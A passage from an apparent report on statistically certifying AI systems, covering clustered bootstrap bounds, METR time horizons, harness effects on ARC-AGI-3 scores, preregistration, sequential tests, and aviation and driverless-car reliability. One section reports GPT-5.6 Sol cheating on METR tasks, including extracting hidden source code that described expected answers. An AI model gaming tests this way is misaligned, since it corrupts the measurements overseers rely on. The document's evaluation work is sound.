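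Gan and colleagues tested the naive certificate on a collection of 32 simple web tasks with eight attempts at each, where outcomes had an intraclass correlation of 0.80. At an error budget of 20%, the certificate allowed the judge to decide 98% of runs. They then redrew the 32 tasks 3,000 times and recomputed the judge's error at the chosen cut-off. The error exceeded the budget in 17.5% of the redraws, and in 6.9% when the budget was 10%. For every other collection, it exceeded the budget in 3.2% of redraws or fewer.

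The redraws are weaker evidence against the naive certificate than they seem. They show how much the error would vary between batches of 32 tasks, but the certificate is a claim about the true error across the whole population of tasks, which is unknown. When Gan and colleagues simulated populations with a known error, they couldn't make the naive certificate fail, even with three designs meant to break it. The true error exceeded the budget in at most 0.3% of trials. They attribute this to the 40-way split, which requires each cut-off to pass at 99.875% confidence. A certifier with one preregistered threshold doesn't have that extra margin, which is why the naive bound did so badly in the running example.

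The split also helps explain why the strict methods certified nothing. Suppose the error budget is 10% and the judge makes no errors at all. Keeping one attempt per task and applying the exact bound requires enough tasks that $0.9^n \le 0.05/40$, which means at least 64 tasks among those the judge decides. Hoeffding's inequality needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(40/0.05)}{2 \times 0.1^2} \approx 334,$$

or 335 in whole tasks. With a single threshold and no split, the numbers would be 29 and 150. In the simulations, the one-attempt method certified nothing with 50 tasks, at most 29% of runs with 100 tasks, and 58% to 69% with 500. Hoeffding's method certified nothing until there were 500 tasks, and still nothing at the highest correlation.

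Gan and colleagues' own method, TASKBOOT, redraws whole tasks and accepts a cut-off only if the error stays within budget in all but the worst 0.125% of redraws. In the simulations, its guarantee failed in at most 1% of trials, even with as few as 20 tasks, and it certified about as many runs as the naive method. The method assumes that tasks are drawn independently from the population where the judge will be used, and that there are enough tasks for redraws to behave like new samples. The 40-way split also helped keep the failure rate low, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary 95% bootstrap bound is reliable with 20 families.

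The method can go wrong below that number. In a collection of 21 code-repair runs from seven tasks, TASKBOOT certified 13 (62%) at an error budget of 10%. Those 13 must have contained no errors, since a single one would have pushed many redraws over the budget. But even if the runs were independent, 13 without an error would give an exact upper bound of 20.6% on the error rate. Redraws from a sample without errors contain no errors either, which is also why the bootstrap is useless for unobserved catastrophes. Gan and colleagues flag the result as outside the range they tested and don't rely on it.

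### How wide real intervals are

METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, where length is how long skilled people need for the task. METR fits a curve of success against task length for each model. To get an interval, METR (2026) resamples task families, then tasks, then attempts, and refits the curve each time. Unlike D'Oro and colleagues, METR treats the task families as a sample. It also weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family of one.

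METR's intervals are wide. In August 2025 it estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026 it released a larger suite, which put the same model at 3 hours 34 minutes, more than 50% longer but within the earlier interval. The suite had grown from 170 to 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR (2026) reports that the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. On a logarithmic scale the upper margin nearly halved, although the suite grew by only a third. The additional long tasks probably account for most of the narrowing, because they show where a strong model starts to fail.

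When a model succeeds at nearly every task, it fails too rarely for evaluators to locate its limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists Claude Mythos Preview at a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. This matters less to a certifier who only needs a lower bound, but "at least 16 hours" reflects the limit of the task suite and isn't a confidence bound.

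Bootstrap intervals can't reveal an error that affects every redraw of the tasks, such as the one METR described in March 2026. The error was in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting the curve, and correcting it lowered the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable versions of the statistical model. According to an outside summary, *impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, most gave results within the published intervals, and the choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of statistical model.

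Redrawing tasks and attempts also doesn't capture error in the human times. METR had measured these for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on a forum, also treats the human times as known, and its author concedes that this makes its intervals too narrow. The post's main claim is that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is about a tenth of METR's estimate, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. The size of that correction depends on the author's model of difficulty, but the concern applies to any certifier with a threshold like 81%, since hard tasks lower a high success rate more than easy ones can raise it.

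Another forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, complains that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap heavily although the newer model was obviously better. But overlap is a poor test of whether two models differ. When both attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard selection lowers both horizons, so the difference between them is more certain than either horizon. The published intervals can't show this because METR redraws tasks separately for each model.

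Higher reliability is much harder to measure. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. This matches the zero-failure formula, which requires 299 runs without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 100. The share of tasks that are broken or wrongly scored would also have to be far below 1%. If it were 2%, even a perfect model would score 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. Certifying a catastrophe rate of 1 in 1,000 would require an even lower rate of false alarms.

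ClawsBench, the office benchmark by Li and colleagues, gives confidence intervals for a plain success rate. In a pilot, repeated attempts at the same task had an intraclass correlation of 0.48, so Li and colleagues computed the intervals by resampling whole tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 63% of 100 attempts, five at each of 20 tasks, with a 95% interval of 42% to 82%. If the attempts had been independent, the interval would have been about 54% to 72%. The pilot correlation implies a margin of about 16 points, but the actual margin was 20 because this model tended to pass or fail a task on all five attempts. A test sized from the pilot would therefore have been too small.

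The zero-count problem occurs in the benchmark's 24 safety tasks. Without instructions for using the office software, Claude Opus 4.6 took no unsafe actions in about 120 attempts, and the bootstrap interval was 0% to 0%. Treating each task as one trial gives an upper bound of 11.7%. With the instructions and a set of general rules, the model took unsafe actions in 23% of attempts. It had been safe without them mainly because it couldn't do the work. Even a correct upper bound from those first attempts would have applied only to the model without the instructions.

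### One-sided bounds with few families

Across these studies, redrawing individual runs gives intervals that are too narrow when runs share a task, and extra attempts at the same tasks do little to help. None of the studies tests the bound an AGI certificate needs, a one-sided bound based on perhaps 20 task families. D'Oro and colleagues simulated two-sided intervals and kept the apps fixed. METR and ClawsBench publish two-sided intervals from real data, where the true values are unknown. TASKBOOT's bound is one-sided, but the 40-way split makes it far stricter than 95%.

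Economists have studied small numbers of groups for longer, since a policy may apply to only a few states or regions. *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, published in 2008 by Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (a different Miller), simulated data with between five and 30 groups. Standard tests that should have given a false positive 5% of the time did so about 10% of the time. A better bootstrap brought the rate back to 5%. It recalculates the standard error in each resample and uses it to measure how far the estimate lies from its original value, which accounts for error in the standard error itself. However, the simulations tested effects in regressions, and they counted false positives in both directions together, so the results don't show which side the errors fall on.

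A certifier has to know on which side an interval misses the true value. A two-sided 95% interval can have exactly 95% coverage even if every miss is a lower limit above the true value. The lower limit is then wrong 5% of the time instead of 2.5%.

Suppose family scores are normally distributed and a basic percentile bootstrap resamples whole families. In theory, the coverage of its one-sided 95% lower bound should be roughly 94% with 20 families, 92% with ten and 89% with five. This shortfall is tolerable, and the $t$ multiplier removes it.

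Family scores for a capable system probably don't follow a bell curve. Suppose the system that is useless in 5% of families succeeds 85.3% of the time in the others. Its true average is then 81%, exactly the threshold. About 36% of samples include none of the families where it is useless. In those samples, the observed score is about 85% and, with the template differences of the running example, the lower bound is usually above 81%. About one evaluation in three would therefore falsely certify the system, instead of one in twenty, and the $t$ multiplier hardly reduces that rate.

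A certifier can run this simulation before the real test, using the planned number of families and a true rate equal to the threshold. The simulation should include rare families where the system is useless, and it should count only the misses where the lower bound is above the true rate.

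## What has to be fixed before the test is run

A 95% bound keeps its 5% error rate only if the evaluators would have done the same calculation whatever the results. If they can choose among several reasonable calculations after seeing the results, they can pick one under which the system passes. In the running example, the lower bound for untested families is 80.8%, only 0.2 points below the threshold, so a small change in the calculation can reverse the verdict.

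| To be fixed in advance | What a later choice could do |
|---|---|
| Task population and sampling | Dropping one family where the system scored 60% raises the overall score from 85% to 86.3% |
| System version, settings and tools | Different software around the same model moved GPT-6 Astra from 62.7% to 99.9% on one benchmark |
| Scoring rule | Counting cheating as success multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon by more than 20 |
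| Definition of a catastrophic event | Reclassifying one borderline failure in 2,995 runs raises the upper bound from 0.10% to 0.16% |
| Exclusions | Blaming 60 of the 300 failures on network faults and discarding those runs raises the score to 87.6% |
| Levels resampled | Holding the families fixed raises the lower bound to 82.9% |
| Thresholds | At 80% instead of 81%, the system passes |
| Confidence | At 90% confidence, the lower bound is 81.7% and the system passes |
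| Sample size | Evaluators who stop when the score looks good overstate the system's ability |
| What happens after a failure | With unlimited retests, an unfit system eventually passes |

Most exclusions are defensible. For example, a network fault isn't the system's mistake, and a family of badly written tasks should be dropped. The exclusion rule has to be applied to successes as well as failures, because evaluators who look for faults only among the failures will discard only failures. Preferably, the person applying it doesn't know how each run ended.

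Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists similar choices in behavioural experiments on AI, including which model to use, how to word prompts and whether to redesign a study after its outcome is known. She argues that these choices are easy to exploit and hard for readers to detect because running another version costs so little.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

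ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The score compares the number of actions the system needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, the software that connects a model to its task. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, and with it Astra keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The "provider adapter" also preserves Astra's private reasoning between actions and condenses long histories.

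| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Sampling error can't explain the 37-point gap between the two harnesses. The hidden test set has 55 games, according to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). If these were a random sample of all such games, the standard error of a 62.7% score would be at most 6.5 points. Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for partial credit, gives a 95% upper bound of 79.2% with the standard harness and a 95% lower bound of 83.4% with the adapter. Against a threshold of 81%, the same model would conclusively fail with the standard harness and conclusively pass with the adapter.

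OpenAI had already argued for the adapter's settings in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the settings raised an earlier model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness then discarded the model's reasoning after every action, which OpenAI's own products don't do. ARC Prize replies that a shared minimal interface gives a fair comparison between companies, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

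For a certificate about use, OpenAI has the better argument, because the operating distribution includes the software that customers receive. The certificate would then cover Astra only with those settings. For ranking models, ARC Prize's harness is the better choice. In its April paper, ARC Prize ruled out any harness on the official leaderboard, but since September it has reported results under both conditions, clearly labelled. A certifier, however, has to reach one verdict, so it must choose the harness before the test.

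Comparisons are also misleading when the test conditions differ. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) traces a widely repeated contrast between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to the use of two different harnesses.

The effort setting also has to be fixed in advance, since it alone moved Astra's standard score between 17.5% and 62.7%. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI's launch page reported the highest score at any effort setting. She also compared archived copies of the page and found that Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. OpenAI attributed differences of a few points to the exact version of the model, the surrounding software and the particular run. That explanation is reasonable for a launch page, but a certificate has to name all three.

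Naming a hosted model may not be enough to fix what is being tested, because its provider can change it without telling anyone. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing business AI systems, accepts that evaluators can't freeze a provider's internals and treats those internals as part of the system under test. A certifier who does the same should record the test dates and state which changes would end the certificate.

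### How to score a system that cheats

Cheating made METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol hard to score. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
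|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The upper end of the first interval is about 3.5 times the estimate, but changing the scoring rule multiplies the estimate by at least 24. If a certifier required the lower limit of the horizon to be at least eight hours, a working day, Sol would fail when cheating counts as failure, because its lower limit is then five hours. Discarding those attempts raises the limit to 13 hours, so Sol would pass, even though METR was left with no data on several informative long tasks.

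METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its standard rule is still the right one for a certificate, because a customer who asks for a working program has no use for one that only passes the tests by cheating. The certifier also has to say who looks for cheating and how, since undetected cheating counts as success. Some cheating, such as breaking into a grading server to find the answers, may need to count as a catastrophic event as well as a failed task.

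### Repeated attempts

If each test has a 5% chance of certifying an unfit system, the chance that at least one of $m$ independent tests does so is

$$1-(1-0.05)^m.$$

If a system that should fail has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent attempts. A developer who reports only a successful attempt can truthfully say that the system passed a test with a 5% error rate.

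The zero-event test is open to this abuse because a single catastrophe ends it and the obvious response is to start again. Suppose the true catastrophe rate is one in 1,000, and the evaluators reset the count after every catastrophe until they get 2,995 clean runs in a row. They will eventually succeed, on average after 20 attempts but only about 19,000 runs, because most failed attempts end early. Those runs would contain about 19 catastrophes, so the rate in the complete record would be very close to the true rate. A system with twice the catastrophe rate would need about 400 attempts and 200,000 runs, which is feasible for automated tests.

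Extending a failed test instead raises the error rate less. Suppose the test is extended to 4,740 runs after one catastrophe, 6,300 after a second and 7,750 after a third. For a system exactly at the threshold, the chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6% after the first extension and to nearly 11% after the third.

Developers often have a good reason to test again, because they have repaired the fault. The earlier results then apply only to the old version, and the new one should have its own test. But the chance of wrongly certifying at least one version still grows with each version tested.

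Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, addressed this problem for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves, where every accepted change persists. They divide a total error budget among the rounds. An equal split of 5% over 20 attempts allows 0.25% for each, so a zero-event test would need about 5,990 clean runs instead of 2,995. They also describe a harmonic schedule, which gives attempt $t$ a share proportional to $1/t$. The first attempt would then need about 4,270 clean runs and the twentieth about 7,270. Allowing twenty attempts therefore requires many fewer than twenty times as many runs per attempt, provided the budget is set before the first one.

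Private rehearsals are harmless if the official test uses tasks the developer has never seen, because the official error rate is still 5% for each version submitted. Every official attempt should go into a public register, including those the developer abandons halfway.

### Looking at the results before the end

Evaluators have good reasons to check the results early. If a system causes five catastrophes in its first 100 runs, they don't need another 2,895. But ordinary confidence bounds assume that the sample size doesn't depend on the results. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) makes this point about the Hoeffding and Wilson bounds, and it also applies to Clopper–Pearson.

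Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose for dangerous capabilities, allows continuous checking. Suppose the certifier sets its two catastrophe rates beforehand at the unacceptable 0.1% and a target of 0.01%. After $n$ runs with $k$ catastrophes, the evidence in favour of the target is the ratio of the probabilities of that record under the two rates:

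$$E = \left(\frac{0.9999}{0.999}\right)^{n-k}\left(\frac{0.0001}{0.001}\right)^{k}.$$

The ratio starts at 1. Each clean run raises it by about 0.09%, and each catastrophe divides it by ten. The evaluators certify as soon as it reaches 20.

This rule works like a bet that the system's catastrophe rate is below 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.1% or more, the bet is fair or unfavourable, so its expected value never rises above the starting stake. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the bet ever multiplies the stake by 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The evaluators can therefore check after every run, for as long as they like, and keep the chance of false certification at or below 5%. Wu and colleagues use the same inequality to decide when a system may adopt a change to itself.

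| Catastrophes so far | Runs needed, fixed test | Runs needed, continuous checking | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 3,330 | 11% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 5,880 | 24% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 8,440 | 34% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 11,000 | 42% |

The certifier would have to choose one row of the fixed test in advance, whereas the sequential test moves down its column as catastrophes occur. A system with a true catastrophe rate of 0.01% eventually passes the sequential test, after about 4,470 runs on average. The fixed test that permits two catastrophes takes 6,300 runs and passes the same system 97% of the time. But the length of the sequential test isn't known in advance, and an unlucky system may need 10,000 runs or more.

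The target rate also matters. With a target of 0.01%, a system whose true rate is 0.05% passes only about half the time, however long the test continues. A target of 0.05% would suit that system better, but it would raise the minimum from 3,330 clean runs to about 5,990. Wald's full test also has a lower limit at which the evaluators stop and fail the system. This limit saves effort on bad systems and can't increase false certification, but it will fail some good systems.

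Every run must also be independent of the others, or at least an unfit system's chance of catastrophe must stay at 0.1% or more whatever happened in earlier runs. Ten instances of one template break this condition. Wald's test can also lose its error guarantee in other uses. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) applies the test to decide when a language model's leading answer has settled, states that the guarantee doesn't hold there, and proposes a different rule that has one.

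A confidence sequence extends the idea from a single threshold to a series of intervals. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a series in which, with at least the stated probability, every interval contains the true value. Evaluators can therefore stop at any point and use the latest interval.

A few planned looks at the data are simpler for the capability bound. If the certifier adds families in four batches and splits the 5% error allowance equally among four looks, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.24. A final bound of the same width then takes about 86% more families, though some other splits require fewer. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient evaluation methods, notes that the savings depend on how close the models are in performance, and that similar models may need almost the full benchmark. The example system would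 be a similarly close case, at 80.8% against a threshold of 81%.

In an example protocol for testing dangerous autonomous abilities, METR suggests a sensible default for unclear results. Evaluators who need to show that a model is below a danger threshold would repeat the tasks, correcting for early stopping, until the whole interval is below the threshold. If they can't achieve that, they would treat the model as above it. But repeating the same tasks reduces only the random variation between runs, so some intervals would never fall below the threshold that way.

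### Passing every test

The certificate requires two bounds to clear their thresholds, and a stricter certificate might require many. If a certifier adopts the ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues and requires a pass on each, the ten tests at 5% don't need the correction that ten attempts would.

The intersection–union argument behind the two-part rule works for any number of tests, whether or not they are independent. With ten tests, an unfit system has at most a 5% chance of passing a test whose threshold it misses, and requiring it to pass the other nine can only lower its chance of being certified. The risk reaches 5% only when the system passes nine tests easily and is exactly at the threshold on the tenth. If it were exactly at the threshold on all ten and the tests were independent, it would pass them all about once in ten trillion tries.

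Requiring a system to pass every test makes a good system more likely to fail. If a system has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, its chance of passing them all is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. Raising that chance to 90% requires a power of about 99% on each test, which takes roughly 80% more observations per test.

The 5% limit holds only if a system must pass every test on the preregistered list. Developers will press for leniency when two out of three good systems fail. But if one failed test could be waived, a system with no social cognition and a 90% chance of passing each of the other nine tests would be certified 39% of the time.

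### Evaluations that were preregistered

Some researchers have preregistered AI experiments, though none of the three examples here tested general capability or catastrophic failure. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) studied how easily a researcher can adjust prompts until a language model, used as a measuring instrument, supports a false conclusion. On 25 March 2026 they registered the datasets, 11 configurations of prompts and settings, the rules for unreadable answers, the outcome measures and the thresholds. They also committed to running the main analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards, because nobody could have tuned the prompts for it.

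That model was Grok 4.20. Seven configurations had produced a false result on the previous model, and six of them did not on Grok. That is 86%, but the exact 95% lower bound is only 48%, even if the configurations are treated as independent. Across all 20 models in the study, released before or after the registration, false results did not carry over to the next model about 73% of the time.

A certifier can't test a future model in place of the one that applied, but can follow the same principle by requiring a frozen system. The developer should freeze it before anyone writes or draws the final tasks, so that neither side can adjust to the other. In their template, Thomas and colleagues also ask for a rule on when to abandon a model because too many of its answers are invalid. In a certification test, abandoning the model should count as a failed attempt.

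*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes stricter technical controls. The researchers committed the full specification to a version-control system before collecting data, so any later change would be visible. They named the exact version of each of three models, and their software checked the version after every call and stopped if it didn't match. But the experiment was small, with five trials per model in each imagined world, so even five successes out of five would give a lower bound of only 55% on the success rate.

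The fourth study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) fixed its conditions in advance, down to the graphics card and driver, and allowed one change of each before the first replication. Its rules said that any recorded deviation would reduce every claim to "descriptive only". A deviation occurred, so the researchers kept to the plan and gave no verdict on that study. A certifier could write a milder rule, under which a deviation voids the certificate only if it could have helped the system, but someone who had already seen the result would then have to judge whether it could have helped.

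### When a fixed test leaks or ages

The main objection to fixing a test in advance is that developers learn what is in it. ARC Prize suspects that this happened to its two earlier benchmarks, which encode colours as numbers. On one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colours for those numbers, although the colours weren't in the prompt. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had been trained on ARC data. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train on those, without seeing the hidden ones.

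Evaluators can preregister a test without publishing its tasks. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes using secret questions, either newly generated or drawn from an encrypted reserve, and publishing a hash of the questions and answers beforehand. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file would almost certainly change the code. Once the examiners release the tasks, outsiders can check them against the hash. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues that sealed tasks aren't enough, because developers could still choose a favourable harness or reveal only their best results. It proposes adding a standard harness, frozen submissions and the release of everything afterwards.

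Hidden tasks stay sealed for only one test if the model runs on its developer's computers, because running the test sends the tasks there. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires providers to agree not to retain the data. ARC Prize acknowledges that some data may still leak, and it plans a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also monitors the gap between public and hidden scores and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign of exposure. The gap is hard to interpret for ARC-AGI-3 because the April paper describes the hidden games as harder than the public ones, while the testing policy describes them as easier.

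New instances of existing tasks are easier to produce than new benchmarks. The certifier registers the program that generates them and draws the random numbers on the day of the test. This prevents a developer from memorising answers, but not from training on the templates. A claim about untested families therefore needs families that the developer hasn't seen, and each retest needs another set of them. If each test uses 20 families, 20 attempts would require 400.

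Tests become outdated even if nothing leaks, because people start using AI systems for different work. But replacement tasks may be easier than the originals. *FutureBench* (2026), which builds questions from recent news events, recommends rerunning a fixed set alongside each new one and reporting the two separately. METR worries more that developers who can revise an evaluation after a model crosses a threshold may be under intense pressure to build one that produces the result they want. The original registration should therefore include the schedule for replacing tasks and the certificate's expiry date.

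## Evidence from aircraft software and driverless cars

Aviation regulators want any failure condition that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this number comes from a goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

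By the Poisson bound, demonstrating this directly at 95% confidence takes three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. The target is not excessively strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. That implies about 100 million flight hours for the fleet, so the test would take as many hours as 30 such fleets fly in 30 years.

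Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would reduce the average time to the first failure to 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. If an observer starts with no opinion and sees software run for $t$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is only 50%. A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds for the next thousand, and very little evidence about the next billion.

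Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that testers can run quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. Many AI agents resemble this case, since testers can run thousands of copies at once, but somebody still has to judge each result. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt was now whether the simulator and the program checking the answers could be trusted.

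### Attempts to shorten the test

Developers usually repair each fault they find, so they might extrapolate the falling failure rate instead of testing the final version long enough to demonstrate its reliability. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aviation target, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

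Longer testing brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures show up first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly 12 times as much testing raised the mean time to failure less than fourfold. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out takes another long test.

Another idea, borrowed from hardware, is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. At one execution per second, the system fails about once in 93 million hours. If the failures are not independent, Butler and Finelli calculate, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours.

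The assumption that separate systems fail independently is hard to defend. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so separately written programs tend to fail on the same ones. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, report recent experiments in which AI agents built on the same model also failed together. If an AI causes a catastrophe in one run out of 1,000 and an AI monitor misses one catastrophe in 1,000, a certifier can't assume the failures are independent and multiply the two rates to get one in a million.

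A developer's record doesn't help much either. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems in ten attempts, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the eleventh has an $11/12$ chance of success under Littlewood and Strigini's formula. That is still an 8% chance of failure, and the calculation assumes that somebody could verify the first ten. Mathematical proofs can establish that software matches a formal description, but the description may not match the real aircraft. Combining these kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than any one alone, though Littlewood and Strigini thought it would still fall far short of one in a billion.

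### What certification relies on instead

Regulators certify airliner software without measuring its failure rate. According to the industry's guidelines, known as DO-178, no available method can estimate that rate with enough confidence, and the guidelines prescribe development practices and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that, since nobody can prove the required rate, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". By 2011 they were complaining that others cited their argument to defend this form of certification. They replied that good practice doesn't guarantee an ultra-reliable system, and that the industry had collected little hard evidence of how much it helps.

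The rest of the aircraft provides some protection if one part fails. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) tells designers to assume that any single component may fail during a flight, however improbable that is, and to make sure the aircraft can still land safely. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines similarly never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand, so a reactor needed separate protection as well. About 30,000 trials without a failure can support a claim of one in 10,000.

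This approach carries over to AI better than the billion-hour target does. Pan and colleagues recommend sending an agent's actions through a separate checkpoint that the agent can't disable. The checkpoint can be a program simple enough for testers to examine thoroughly, such as one that recognises an attempt to delete a database and asks a person to confirm it. Such a checkpoint would be much less useful against harmful medical advice, which no simple rule can reliably recognise.

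### 275 million miles

Driverless cars have a less demanding target because human drivers kill people fairly often. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were no worse. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so at 95% confidence the distance without a death is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

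A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much more driving. For cars that are 20% safer, RAND estimated about 5 billion miles, over which people would cause 54 deaths and the cars about 43. Even then, the cars would have only about an even chance of passing, because a few more deaths than expected would push the upper bound above the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish the cars' safety, as measured by deaths and injuries, before they go on sale.

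In a mailing-list post, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, the safety engineer Peter Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, so fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths. On his reading of RAND's graph, a million miles would be enough, which implies that human drivers crash about three times per million miles. Martyn Thomas (2016), replying in the same thread, added that the cars would have to face the same conditions as the human drivers, and equally often.

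Using these rates, the table shows what a fleet's mileage can reveal.

| Miles driven | Crashes expected from human drivers | Deaths expected from human drivers | Upper bound on the cars' death rate if nobody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 60 | 0.2 | 13.7 times the human rate |
| 100 million | 300 | 1.1 | 2.7 times |
| 275 million | 825 | 3.0 | Equal |

*Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo, Google's sister company, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020. That is plenty for comparing the cars' crash rate with that of human drivers. If the cars crashed half as often as people, they would have about 30 crashes over that distance, with an upper confidence bound of about 41, well below the 60 expected of human drivers. The mileage is far too low for comparing death rates, and five times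 as much would still be too little. Test cars also usually carried a safety driver, so their record reflects the performance of the car and driver together.

An AI certifier can't easily make Bishop's substitution. Crashes help estimate deaths because the link between them is physical and fairly stable. Nobody knows how many ordinary failed tasks correspond to one catastrophe, so the example system's 300 failures are almost no help in estimating its catastrophe rate.

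### Conservative Bayesian inference

Zhao and colleagues reworked the RAND problem to take account of what engineers know before road testing. They ask the assessor for a confidence $\theta$ that the car already meets an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, and for a lower limit on any car's death rate, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. They don't ask for a complete prior distribution, because people tend to fill in the missing details with assumptions they can't justify.

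Infinitely many priors fit these two statements. The method uses whichever one is least favourable to the claim that the death rate is below some limit $p$. If there have been no deaths, that prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at the goal and the remaining $1-\theta$ just above the limit, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one. Each clean mile then shifts the odds slightly towards the good car. For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1:

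$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\,e^{(p-\varepsilon)n} = 19, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln\!\big(19(1-\theta)/\theta\big)}{p-\varepsilon}.$$

Zhao and colleagues set the goal at 100 times safer than human drivers and the limit at the human rate. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal has odds of 9 to 1, so the driving only has to roughly double those odds. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million miles. The required mileage equals RAND's when the starting confidence is close to 50%.

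The reduction in road testing comes almost entirely from the prior confidence $\theta$. If $\theta$ were 95%, the car would need no road test. The worst-case prior protects the assessor from hidden assumptions about the shape of the distribution, but not from setting $\theta$ too high.

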